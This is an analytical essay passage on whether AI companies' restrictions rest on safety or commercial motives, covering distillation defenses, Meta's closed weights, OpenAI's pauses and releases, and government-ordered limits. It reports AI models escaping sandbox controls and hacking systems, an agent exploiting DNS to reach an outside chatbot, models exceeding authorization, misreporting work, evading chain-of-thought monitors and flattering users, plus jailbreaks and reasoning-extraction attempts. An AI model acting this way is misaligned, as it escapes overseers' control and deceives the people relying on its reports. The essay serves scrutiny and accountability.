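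Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had published tests of Zhipu's GLM-5.3. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) reported Anthropic's finding that the model had weak safeguards and would easily produce harmful content. The safety argument needs this kind of evidence. It would be more convincing if the tester did not compete with Zhipu, and the tests do not show how much of GLM-5.3's ability came from American models.

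许 describes three layers of defense:

- Anthropic limits who can get at the reasoning. API accounts created after August 31, 2026 cannot edit the earlier context of a conversation with its newest models, which had been a way to make repeated attempts at extracting protected reasoning. Older models cannot read the reasoning of newer ones.
- Classifiers look for attempts to extract the reasoning, such as a request to translate it into another language. Anthropic puts their false-positive rate below 0.1 percent.
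- Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits. Since September 24, Anthropic has also charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block.

The reduction is less definite than it sounds. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that distillers now extract reasoning tokens at a rate "10 to 100 times lower" than before. The two ends of that range differ by a factor of ten. The figure also doesn't cover ordinary answers, which a rival can train on. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out that it is an internal estimate. Such an estimate can easily miss distillers Anthropic hasn't noticed. Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get past all the new defenses, and that it doesn't know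 how long the results will last.

Even a perfect count of copying would not measure harm. A drop in the count would show that rivals were getting less from Claude, which is the commercial benefit. Showing a safety benefit would require evidence that dangerous models had become weaker or rarer because of the restriction.

Legitimate customers are affected too. Some developers had to update their software. At a false-positive rate of just under 0.1 percent, a business that sent a million harmless requests could have nearly 1,000 of them blocked, and might have to pay for the blocked requests.

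The commercial loss Anthropic named was the revenue it gave up by turning distillers away. 许 reports that the company called this revenue substantial and said it had refused trillions of tokens of traffic. Anthropic added that the industry's incentives mostly favor doing nothing, since defenses are expensive and distillers are paying customers. At Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, several trillion tokens would be worth a few hundred million dollars at most. By comparison, Anthropic's annualized sales had already reached $19 billion early in the year.

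That sacrifice is real, but it doesn't show whether the motive was safety or business, because a company that cared only about profit would also refuse a customer who was buying its product in order to undersell it. In its February post, Anthropic mentioned that rivals could acquire its capabilities cheaply and quickly, but it did not give lost sales as a reason to stop them. Prospective investors were probably another audience for the October post, since Anthropic's shares began trading a little over a month later and investors would want to know how easily a competitor could copy the product.

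### Bans on competing models and on customers in China

Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to use Claude to build competing models, and the company says the Chinese labs broke those terms. *License to Distill*, a legal analysis by the investment firm Variant, sorts the claims a company could bring against a distiller into copyright, breach of contract, and torts and other statutory claims. Copyright protects original works of human authorship, so it is an uncertain basis for a claim over text that a model wrote, which makes the contract more important.

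A ban on competitors fits a commercial reason much better than a safety reason, because it applies equally to developers with excellent safeguards and developers with none. If the aim were only to stop dangerous copies, Anthropic could make exceptions for careful developers. The company can reply that it can't practically inspect every customer's safety work. But it doesn't need a safety reason for the rule, since sellers in many industries refuse to help competitors copy their products.

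Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and gives national security as its only reason. The rule shuts out Chinese labs, but also Chinese hospitals, retailers and banks that would never train a rival model. A company that only wanted to hinder competitors would have little reason to give up those sales, so national security is a more believable reason for this rule than safety is for the contract ban.

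Resellers evade the restriction on a large scale through networks of fake accounts that mix distillation traffic with ordinary requests. When Anthropic closes one account, another replaces it. The company found more than 20,000 accounts in a single network.

The US government has taken the American companies' side. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026) named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI in addition to the three labs Anthropic had accused in February. The agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and said it greatly shortened development and cut its cost.

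The agencies also wrote that the practice was "threatening U.S. technological leadership". They treat the commercial lead of American companies as a security matter in itself. Anthropic's argument that distillation undermines export controls on advanced chips is similar, because the controls exist to preserve an American lead. People who accept this view will see little conflict between Anthropic's interest and the public's, while others, including most people in China, will see a company asking its government to protect its market.

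### Meta's retreat from open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights, or parameters, gives away the model itself. Anyone can run it, change it and remove its safeguards, competitors can build on it for free, and the developer can't take it back. Open weights therefore raise a more extreme version of the problem with distillation, and a company that keeps its weights private protects both the public and its own investment.

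Meta was the best-known American company to publish weights, with its Llama models. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that the company wanted to share as broadly as possible the benefits of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. But he expected "novel safety concerns" and wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, took this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to open-source less. In April 2026 Meta released a new flagship model, Muse Spark, without its weights.

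The TechRepublic article *Mark Zuckerberg* offered a commercial explanation. It claimed that opening Llama had backfired financially rather than on safety, when DeepSeek released better and cheaper models based on it. It also took the brevity of Zuckerberg's remark about safety as a hint of self-interest.

This is an outlet's assertion, and it is only partly right about DeepSeek, which built some smaller versions of R1 on Llama but the main model on its own V3. The general point is still reasonable. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it lost few sales by giving Llama away. But the release also provided competitors with a free starting point, which became harder to justify once some of them were ahead.

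Zuckerberg's reason is hard to test because he was warning about future systems, not explaining a particular release. He could have been sincere about superintelligence while Meta kept a much less capable model closed for business reasons.

Meta has not given up on openness. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* describes a new open-source Muse model and a 14-page letter in which Zuckerberg argued that distributing AI broadly guards against concentrated power. The letter is compatible with the earlier statement, since a company can put AI in everyone's hands through a free app without publishing any weights. But Zuckerberg has now cited preventing harm as a reason both to hold some models back and to spread AI widely, so no one can predict what Meta will do next from that principle alone.

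PPC Land, a marketing news site, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" and 16 of "open source" in that letter of about 6,500 words, but no mention of advertising. Advertising pays for Meta's models, so the omission leaves readers to work out the company's commercial interest for themselves, though it doesn't make the argument about power wrong.

### Do these restrictions entrench the leaders?

虎嗅网's *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, makes a strong case that Anthropic presents a commercial dispute as a security threat. Its pseudonymous author, who also calls the founders of Chinese labs politically stupid in the title, accuses Anthropic of using the term "distillation attack" for three different complaints: breach of contract, fake accounts, and secretly forwarding users' requests across borders. The author argues that combining them encourages the United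 States to outlaw training on another model's output.

The author also thinks that powerful companies rewrite the rules to suit themselves, calling AI training fair learning when they need other people's material but objecting when others want to learn from theirs. Distillation is one of the cheaper ways to catch up, so if every leading company succeeds in blocking it, fewer developers will be able to afford to compete.

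Critics can fairly call a blanket ban on training with a model's output inconsistent, but that doesn't excuse 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which any seller would be right to close. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model is also entitled to refuse to help a competitor copy it, without giving safety as the reason.

In addition to the right to refuse customers, Anthropic asked for "rapid, coordinated action" by the industry, policymakers and others. A company can choose its own customers for commercial reasons, but when it asks governments and other companies to act against its rivals, the public needs to know how much harm that would prevent.

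The safety argument works only if the leader is more careful than the developers it holds back. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 suggest that this is true of at least one rival, but they do not show it for everyone the contract ban covers, including other American companies and academic groups.

The safety benefit also depends on the leader using its lead carefully. If the new defenses slow down less careful rivals, Anthropic has less reason to think it can't adopt its strictest safety standards alone. Its promise to delay some very capable models when it is clearly ahead should also apply more often. If Anthropic instead used the extra time to move faster, the defenses would still protect its revenue but lose much of their safety benefit.

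### Is it better to name one reason or two?

OpenAI admitted that competition was one reason it hid o1's reasoning, as it had when it withheld the details of GPT-4. This was useful to developers, who could then ask which parts of the restriction competition explained. An obvious candidate was the lack of a reasoning summary in the API. The admission did OpenAI little harm, since nobody expects a company to give its rivals free training data.

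But a list of factors is also hard to disprove. OpenAI did not say which one mattered most, or whether it would have shown the reasoning if monitoring had been its only concern. If critics had refuted the monitoring argument, the company could have cited competition instead and kept the reasoning hidden.

A company that gives safety as its only reason invites more suspicion, especially when its commercial interest is obvious, but it makes a claim that outsiders can test. If Anthropic wants to stop distillation only because copies lack safeguards, it should be willing to let a developer with strong safeguards train on Claude's output. If Meta keeps weights private only because of danger, it should be able to name the dangerous ability a closed model has and publish the weights of models without that ability.

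## How do companies explain delaying, loosening or retiring a product?

Restrictions that hold back rivals also protect revenue, so people are suspicious of the safety reasons given for them. A company that delays a product usually loses sales and gives competitors time to catch up, which makes a safety reason easier to believe. But when a company loosens a restriction, it can earn money by declaring that a danger has passed. OpenAI made all these kinds of decisions between April 2025 and November 2026, and it offered very different amounts of evidence for them.

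### OpenAI's training pauses of August and September 2026

In July 2026, some OpenAI models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet while the company was testing how well they could hack. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article.

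On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the break-in, had reached the Critical level of hacking ability. A model at that level can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

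In April 2025, OpenAI committed in its *Preparedness Framework* not to release a model that reaches the High level until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. Readers of the framework could have predicted in 2025 roughly what OpenAI would have to do about Astra.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) pointed out that the pause covered only some aspects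 of training.

OpenAI said the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" and that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. It also admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered all training runs in which models used tools. But the company gave no scores for Astra's hacking ability in the post and did not say what evidence would allow the largest run to begin.

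TechSpot complained that OpenAI never said when the slowdown had started or when it would end, and questioned how much a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders had influenced the company. Sanders posted about the issue on August 10, after OpenAI had announced the slowdown of Astra. The company had also restricted its research systems immediately after the July break-in. The threat therefore can't explain either step, though it may have made OpenAI more eager to publicize them.

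OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had said a few days earlier that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. It's hard to say whether the coming share sale made OpenAI more or less likely to delay, because some investors might have disliked the delay and others might have found it reassuring.

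A second pause followed an incident on September 20, when an AI agent doing a training task that involved web search found a flaw in the settings of the DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitoring noticed within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, but that the company took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added barriers in two independent layers.

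OpenAI's August post said that if monitoring flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. Otherwise they were expected to pause the activity. If the September alert was of that kind, the two and a half hours staff took was about five times the limit. Outsiders can make this comparison and ask about it because OpenAI published both figures.

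### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI began selling the original GPT-6 Astra in early September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had confirmed on September 1 that the model met the Critical threshold for hacking and would need stronger safeguards. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, OpenAI planned to release an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October that was supposed to be much better at handling tasks without human help.

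On September 28, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the launch. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. One tested whether the model did only what its user had authorized, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done.

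Jain said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior. An agent that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle is more useful, but it's also more likely to open a file or use an account without permission. Its developer therefore can't eliminate the unauthorized behavior without losing some of the persistence that customers would pay for.

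None of the news reports of Jain's explanation included a score, the size of either decline or the level the model should have reached. Headlines said the model lied and cheated, but an agent can also give a false report because it lost track of its work, and the published information doesn't show how often either happened. The Preparedness Framework is little help here because its thresholds cover how dangerous a model's abilities may become, and GPT-6.1 Astra failed on its behavior.

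OpenAI could easily have published more. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on obeying restrictions and on avoiding deception of users, which are close to the two areas in which the update got worse. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for GPT-6.1 Terra, another model in the same series, also covers deception. OpenAI publishes system cards for models it deploys, so the model it considered unsafe got less public documentation than the ones it considered safe. By contrast, Anthropic published a full card for Claude Mythos Preview in April while withholding the model.

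The timing invited some suspicion, because it would have suited a company that wanted to look responsible in Washington. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the news, while the industry was under pressure over how people could abuse its models, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was expected to attend. On the day of the news, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

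But OpenAI may not have chosen the date, since the Journal broke the story. It was also an awkward day to admit a failure, because Altman was due to give the keynote at OpenAI's developer conference the next morning, and an improved agent would have been an obvious thing to show there. On the other hand, the delay probably hurt OpenAI less than it seemed to, since it only held back an update to GPT-6 Astra, which was less than four weeks old.

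Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected responses from British academics. Fazl Barez of Oxford thought it was great news that a company would stop a release when safety tests fell short, but he also wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how the company had decided. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail and found it peculiar that anyone was debating the decision. He also said the information released so far didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm. Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield, the least impressed of the three, wanted governments to lead regulation and said that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, "the less change we see".

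### What changed with GPT-6.2 Astra

Seven weeks later, on November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, ending the long wait for a better agent. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports the company's claim that the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

This time OpenAI published a system card. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", and its overview is reproduced in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). According to the overview, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its makers intend, but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

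That is close to one of the two faults for which OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. Perhaps GPT-6.2 was only slightly worse than GPT-6 while GPT-6.1 was far worse, or perhaps GPT-6.1's problem with staying in scope mattered more. OpenAI may also have relaxed its standard. Choosing among these explanations would require knowing GPT-6.1's scores and the level OpenAI required in September.

Mowshowitz had already considered GPT-6 Astra "pretty misaligned", so he was not much reassured that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same. He argued that similar scores could even mean alignment was getting worse, because tests become more misleading as models improve. The results in the card partly support this worry. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. OpenAI deserves credit for putting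 all of this in the overview, where critics could find it quickly.

### The requirements OpenAI published in November

The day after the launch, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out what a model must go through on its way to the public. 日本時事新聞 summarizes the three stages:

- **Research.** Frontier models train without an internet connection, behind several layers of isolation. OpenAI's own strongest models keep trying to break out, as a test. If a model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and stops the work automatically.
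- **Internal use.** Before employees can use a model in their ordinary work, it must go through tests of its alignment and of how easy it is to monitor. OpenAI calls this step a major change in risk, because the model can now reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code.
- **Public release.** OpenAI runs more safety tests, publishes a system card and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers. It also reviews the alerts from internal use.

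A model has to pass a safety review before it moves up a stage, and the review covers the safeguards as well as the model. OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release if the evidence is insufficient. The foundation's safety committee oversees the process and can stop a release itself. OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

The requirements are most precise about technical controls. OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, using a central system that doesn't depend on how individual researchers wrote their programs. This addresses only part of what went wrong in September, when monitoring raised the alarm quickly and most of the delay came afterward. A faster switch helps little if people still need two hours to decide to use it, although the automatic stop should help when a model gets online. The document is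 less precise about how models must behave. It requires alignment tests but, at least in the Japanese summary, gives no score below which OpenAI would refuse to release a model, so if another model falls short as Astra did, outsiders still won't know what standard it missed.

### ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI presented much less evidence when it wanted to loosen its rules. On October 14, 2025, Altman wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health. He said it could now safely relax the restrictions in most cases because it had new tools and had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues." From December, it would allow verified adults to have erotic conversations, a planned feature the press called "adult mode."

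The post gave no evidence for the claim about mental health. It presented the change as treating adults like adults, and did not discuss what OpenAI might earn from it. Altman had been more open about what the company might gain two months earlier, when the interviewer Cleo Abram asked him for a decision that was best for the world but not for winning. He mentioned that OpenAI had not put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT, so he evidently understood that such a feature could bring in users.

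On October 27, OpenAI published estimates of how many users were in distress, along with clinicians' ratings of its new model. It also used both to defend its safety router. The estimate most relevant to erotica was that about 0.15 percent of weekly users sent messages that suggested heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That is over a million people, since more than 800 million use ChatGPT each week.

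Steven Adler, who had led product safety at OpenAI, responded in The New York Times the next day. He argued that OpenAI should prove it had fixed the problem, not just ask people to take its word. He welcomed the new figures, but they were not compared with earlier months. He wanted OpenAI to report such numbers on a regular schedule, as some social media companies do for harmful content.

The main gap, as Adler pointed out, is that Altman claimed a problem had become smaller, but a single estimate can't show a decline. OpenAI's tests did show that the new model gave better answers, which is a good reason to expect less harm, but they didn't measure how those answers affected users. The tests were also done on a product without erotica, and a person who is already attached to a chatbot might respond very differently once it can flirt with them.

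In February 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination. She called the allegation "absolutely false". The Journal also reported that, before she left, she had told colleagues she opposed adult mode. She worried it would harm users and doubted that the company could keep adult material away from teenagers or reliably block content that exploited children. OpenAI said her departure was not related to any issue she had raised.

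No public evidence establishes why she lost her job. The Journal later reported that OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages had at one point classified about 12 percent of minors as adults, which bears on her doubts about teenagers. The Journal also reported that the company's advisers on well-being had opposed the feature.

OpenAI missed its December date for adult mode and then a new target in the first quarter of 2026. In March it said it was postponing the feature to concentrate on work that mattered to more users. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. By then OpenAI was cutting back on side projects, so it had both commercial and safety reasons to stop. It publicly explained the March delay mostly in terms of priorities, although the Journal had reported facts that would have justified a delay on safety grounds.

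### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

One of OpenAI's most informative explanations concerned a GPT-4o update that flattered users. The company finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later. It first published a short apology, then a longer account on May 2 of how the model had passed its tests.

OpenAI had changed how it rewarded the model in training, including by adding a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People often like answers that agree with them, and the company believed the new signal had weakened the one that had limited flattery.

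The update then passed OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy, its term for this kind of flattery, so the testers had no score to support their impression. The company launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. It promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence was a matter of judgment.

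This account is persuasive partly because it embarrasses OpenAI, which admitted that it had chosen users' approval over its testers' doubts. OpenAI did not discuss revenue, but a company that sells subscriptions has an obvious interest in answers that users like. The promise also helps to explain OpenAI's decision 17 months later to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behavior, before the public had used it.

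### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI gave different reasons each time it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. On August 7, 2025, it launched GPT-5 and took GPT-4o and other older models off the menu. It presented this as a simplification, since a new router would choose the model for users. Many users were upset, and some described losing GPT-4o as losing a friend. Within about a day, Altman said paying subscribers could have it back.

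Altman called it a mistake to remove models so suddenly when people depended on them. He also wrote that some users' attachment to particular models felt stronger than their attachment to earlier technology, and that OpenAI did not want to reinforce delusions in fragile people. The company brought GPT-4o back for the sake of its users, despite voicing a concern that weighed against doing so. It did not publish an assessment of whether the model was safe for the people who wanted it most.

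OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good on February 13, 2026. It said that it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time and liked its warmth, and that newer models now offered more of what they wanted. It also said that 0.1 percent of users chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates the model's popularity among the people who could choose it, because only paying subscribers had the option and most ChatGPT users don't pay.

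By then OpenAI also faced several lawsuits in which families and users blamed GPT-4o for suicides and delusions. The company at first kept the model available to outside developers through the API. That is consistent with concern about vulnerable people using ChatGPT, but equally consistent with low usage, and it doesn't suggest that OpenAI considered the model dangerous in every setting. The retirement announcement was the least informative of OpenAI's explanations for its decisions about GPT-4o, and did not mention the lawsuits or any saving in computing costs.

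### Grok's image tools

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs, and it often complied. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The most visible early response from xAI, which was about to become part of SpaceX, was to limit the image tool to paying customers.

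On January 9, Grok began telling people on X that image generation and editing were limited to paying subscribers. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said this simply turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service". People could also still use the tools for free elsewhere, including in Grok's own app.

A few days later, X said it had introduced technical measures to stop Grok's account from editing pictures to put real people in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. It defended the payment rule as an extra layer of protection that would help it hold abusers accountable. This is partly right, since subscribers have given the company payment details and fewer people can misuse a tool that costs money. But X made this argument after it introduced the rule, and the argument doesn't explain why paying users should have been able to digitally undress strangers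 in the meantime.

X published no figures on how many abusive requests the payment rule had stopped, and it did not mention the extra subscriptions it might sell. When Reuters reporters tested Grok later in January, it still produced sexualized images in response to most of their prompts, even when they said the person had not consented.

### Thresholds, data and costs compared

| Decision | Threshold named beforehand? | Data shown? | Business effect admitted? |
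|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing Astra and pausing training, August 2026 | Yes for Astra's hacking ability; no for the wider pause | Figures on monitoring, no hacking scores in the August 18 post | Yes: "great cost and delays" |
| Pausing training, September 2026 | No | A timeline of the incident | Not in detail |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | No | Two declines named, no scores | Only generally, in November |
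| Announcing adult mode | No | Yes, two weeks later, without a trend | No |
| Withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update | No | A detailed account of testing, few figures | Partly: users' approval had prevailed |
| Retiring GPT-4o | No | One usage figure | No |
| Limiting Grok's image tools | No | None | No |

OpenAI set a threshold in advance only for a dangerous ability. It could also have set one before loosening a rule, for instance by stating that it would allow erotica only if its age checks let through less than a certain share of minors. The 12 percent error rate would then have counted as a failed test instead of one objection among many.

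OpenAI explained itself best after something had gone wrong. After the flattering update and each of the two escapes, it gave an account of what had happened and what staff had missed. GPT-6.1 Astra never reached the public, so OpenAI had no public failure to explain and said very little. People who approve of the cautious decision not to release it therefore have little evidence to cite against those who suspect a publicity stunt.

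Companies were also more willing to admit what a safety decision cost than what it might earn. OpenAI said publicly that its security work was expensive, which made its commitment look more serious. Neither OpenAI nor X volunteered that erotica or a paid image tool might bring in money, even though readers had the most reason to wonder about revenue in those cases.

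## Who answers for a restriction the government asked for?

OpenAI made its own decision to slow Astra and shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. In June 2026, however, the US government got two companies to restrict models they wanted to sell. It ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users and asked OpenAI to limit a launch to customers officials had approved. Restrictions like these are harder to question because the company can say it only complied and the government can say its reasons are secret.

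### A voluntary process, then an order

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave officials 60 days to design a "voluntary framework" with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model", give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models counted, using a classified test of hacking ability. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing and creates no rights that anyone could enforce against the government in court.

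Just Security, a legal affairs site, argued that the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing unless an existing statute allowed it or Congress passed a new one.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its existing authority over exports to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, three days after it released the models. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. *Complaint* (2026), which the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed in a lawsuit over the secrecy of the government's rules, states that the company had 90 minutes to comply and that officials had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model.

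Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone, including American customers, whom the order did not cover.

### What each side said the danger was

Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It said officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, essentially asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said it would comply but disagreed that such a finding justified recalling the model.

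The public learned the government's side mostly through the press. *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), by the risk intelligence firm RANE, described reports that Amazon had told the administration about a jailbreak and that the White House worried about China's access to Mythos 5. That worry makes sense in principle, because Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, so anyone who fully defeated Fable 5's safeguards would get Mythos 5's hacking skills.

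According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon researchers had not got that far. They got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tested could reproduce the exploit. If a Chinese model could already do this, keeping Fable 5 away from Chinese users would have achieved little.

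Anthropic had a commercial interest in getting its product back on the market, so its tests need outside support. Some support comes from Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former security chief at Facebook, who reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. He found no risks that other public models didn't also present, according to O'Brien (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*.

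The order also fit the danger poorly, because export controls apply by nationality and a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal. Officials apparently used the legal tool they had, and its limits determined who lost access.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that officials were not very frightened by the model and were punishing Anthropic for having tried to limit Claude's military use. This accuses a government, rather than a company, of using safety as a pretext. The feud was real, but it can't explain why the administration also restricted OpenAI two weeks later. The presidential adviser David Sacks blamed Anthropic for the alarm, saying that Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos."

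### How the two models came back

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of US organizations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that its work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress". Fable 5 had more safeguards but stayed off for several more days, perhaps because a few organizations are easier to vet than the general public. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

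By then Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic still maintained that the technique had exposed only "routine defensive cybersecurity work", so it had tightened its product against something it did not consider dangerous. If a programmer complains to Anthropic, the company can cite the order, and officials can respond that Anthropic designed the classifier.

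Anthropic reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, had tried the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The public had only Anthropic's account of those findings. That month, officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

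Lutnick's public explanation was brief and vague. He described two weeks of work to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. As of September, according to Protect Democracy, the government had not published the names of the partners that first regained access to Mythos 5 or the criteria for choosing them.

Anthropic also became more conciliatory. On June 12 it had complained that the action was not transparent, fair, clear or grounded in technical facts. On June 30 it called the outcome "a constructive resolution" and promised the government expanded early access to some models, dedicated staff and computing power for tests. It still asked for rules written into law and applied equally to all frontier developers. But it had good reason not to keep arguing with the department, which had just taken away its best product for more than two weeks and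 could do so again.

### OpenAI's approved customers

On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the administration would get its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. O'Brien reports that there were about 20 of these customers and that OpenAI had not named any. The company said it was acting at the government's request but did not think such a process "should become the long-term default." It expected to offer the model more broadly within weeks.

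OpenAI also gave its own safety reasons. It said that Sol did not cross the company's risk threshold and was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, but that combining it with other tools might create unforeseen risks. It cited that uncertainty and the model's greater abilities as reasons for stronger safeguards and a phased release.

The two reasons may explain different parts of the decision. OpenAI's uncertainty could explain a slow release, but the company could have chosen the first customers itself. The government's request explains why officials approved them. OpenAI was more open about the request than many companies are, and its objection to the process makes it unlikely that it would have chosen this arrangement unprompted.

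It's less clear how free OpenAI was to refuse. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had shown that it could act against a model already on sale. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that the administration was choosing who got access company by company: "No law. No process. No oversight."

### The testing framework that stayed secret

The framework was supposed to replace this improvisation. The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the document but would not publish it. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, one official told Axios that the material was unclassified but that this didn't mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone. Fortune's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that officials went over the framework the next day with companies including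 Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

*Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026), citing people briefed on those meetings, reported that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". Companies that weren't invited complained of unfairness, and they also might not volunteer for a review they knew too little about, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported critics' fear that the government was quietly deciding who would get a head start.

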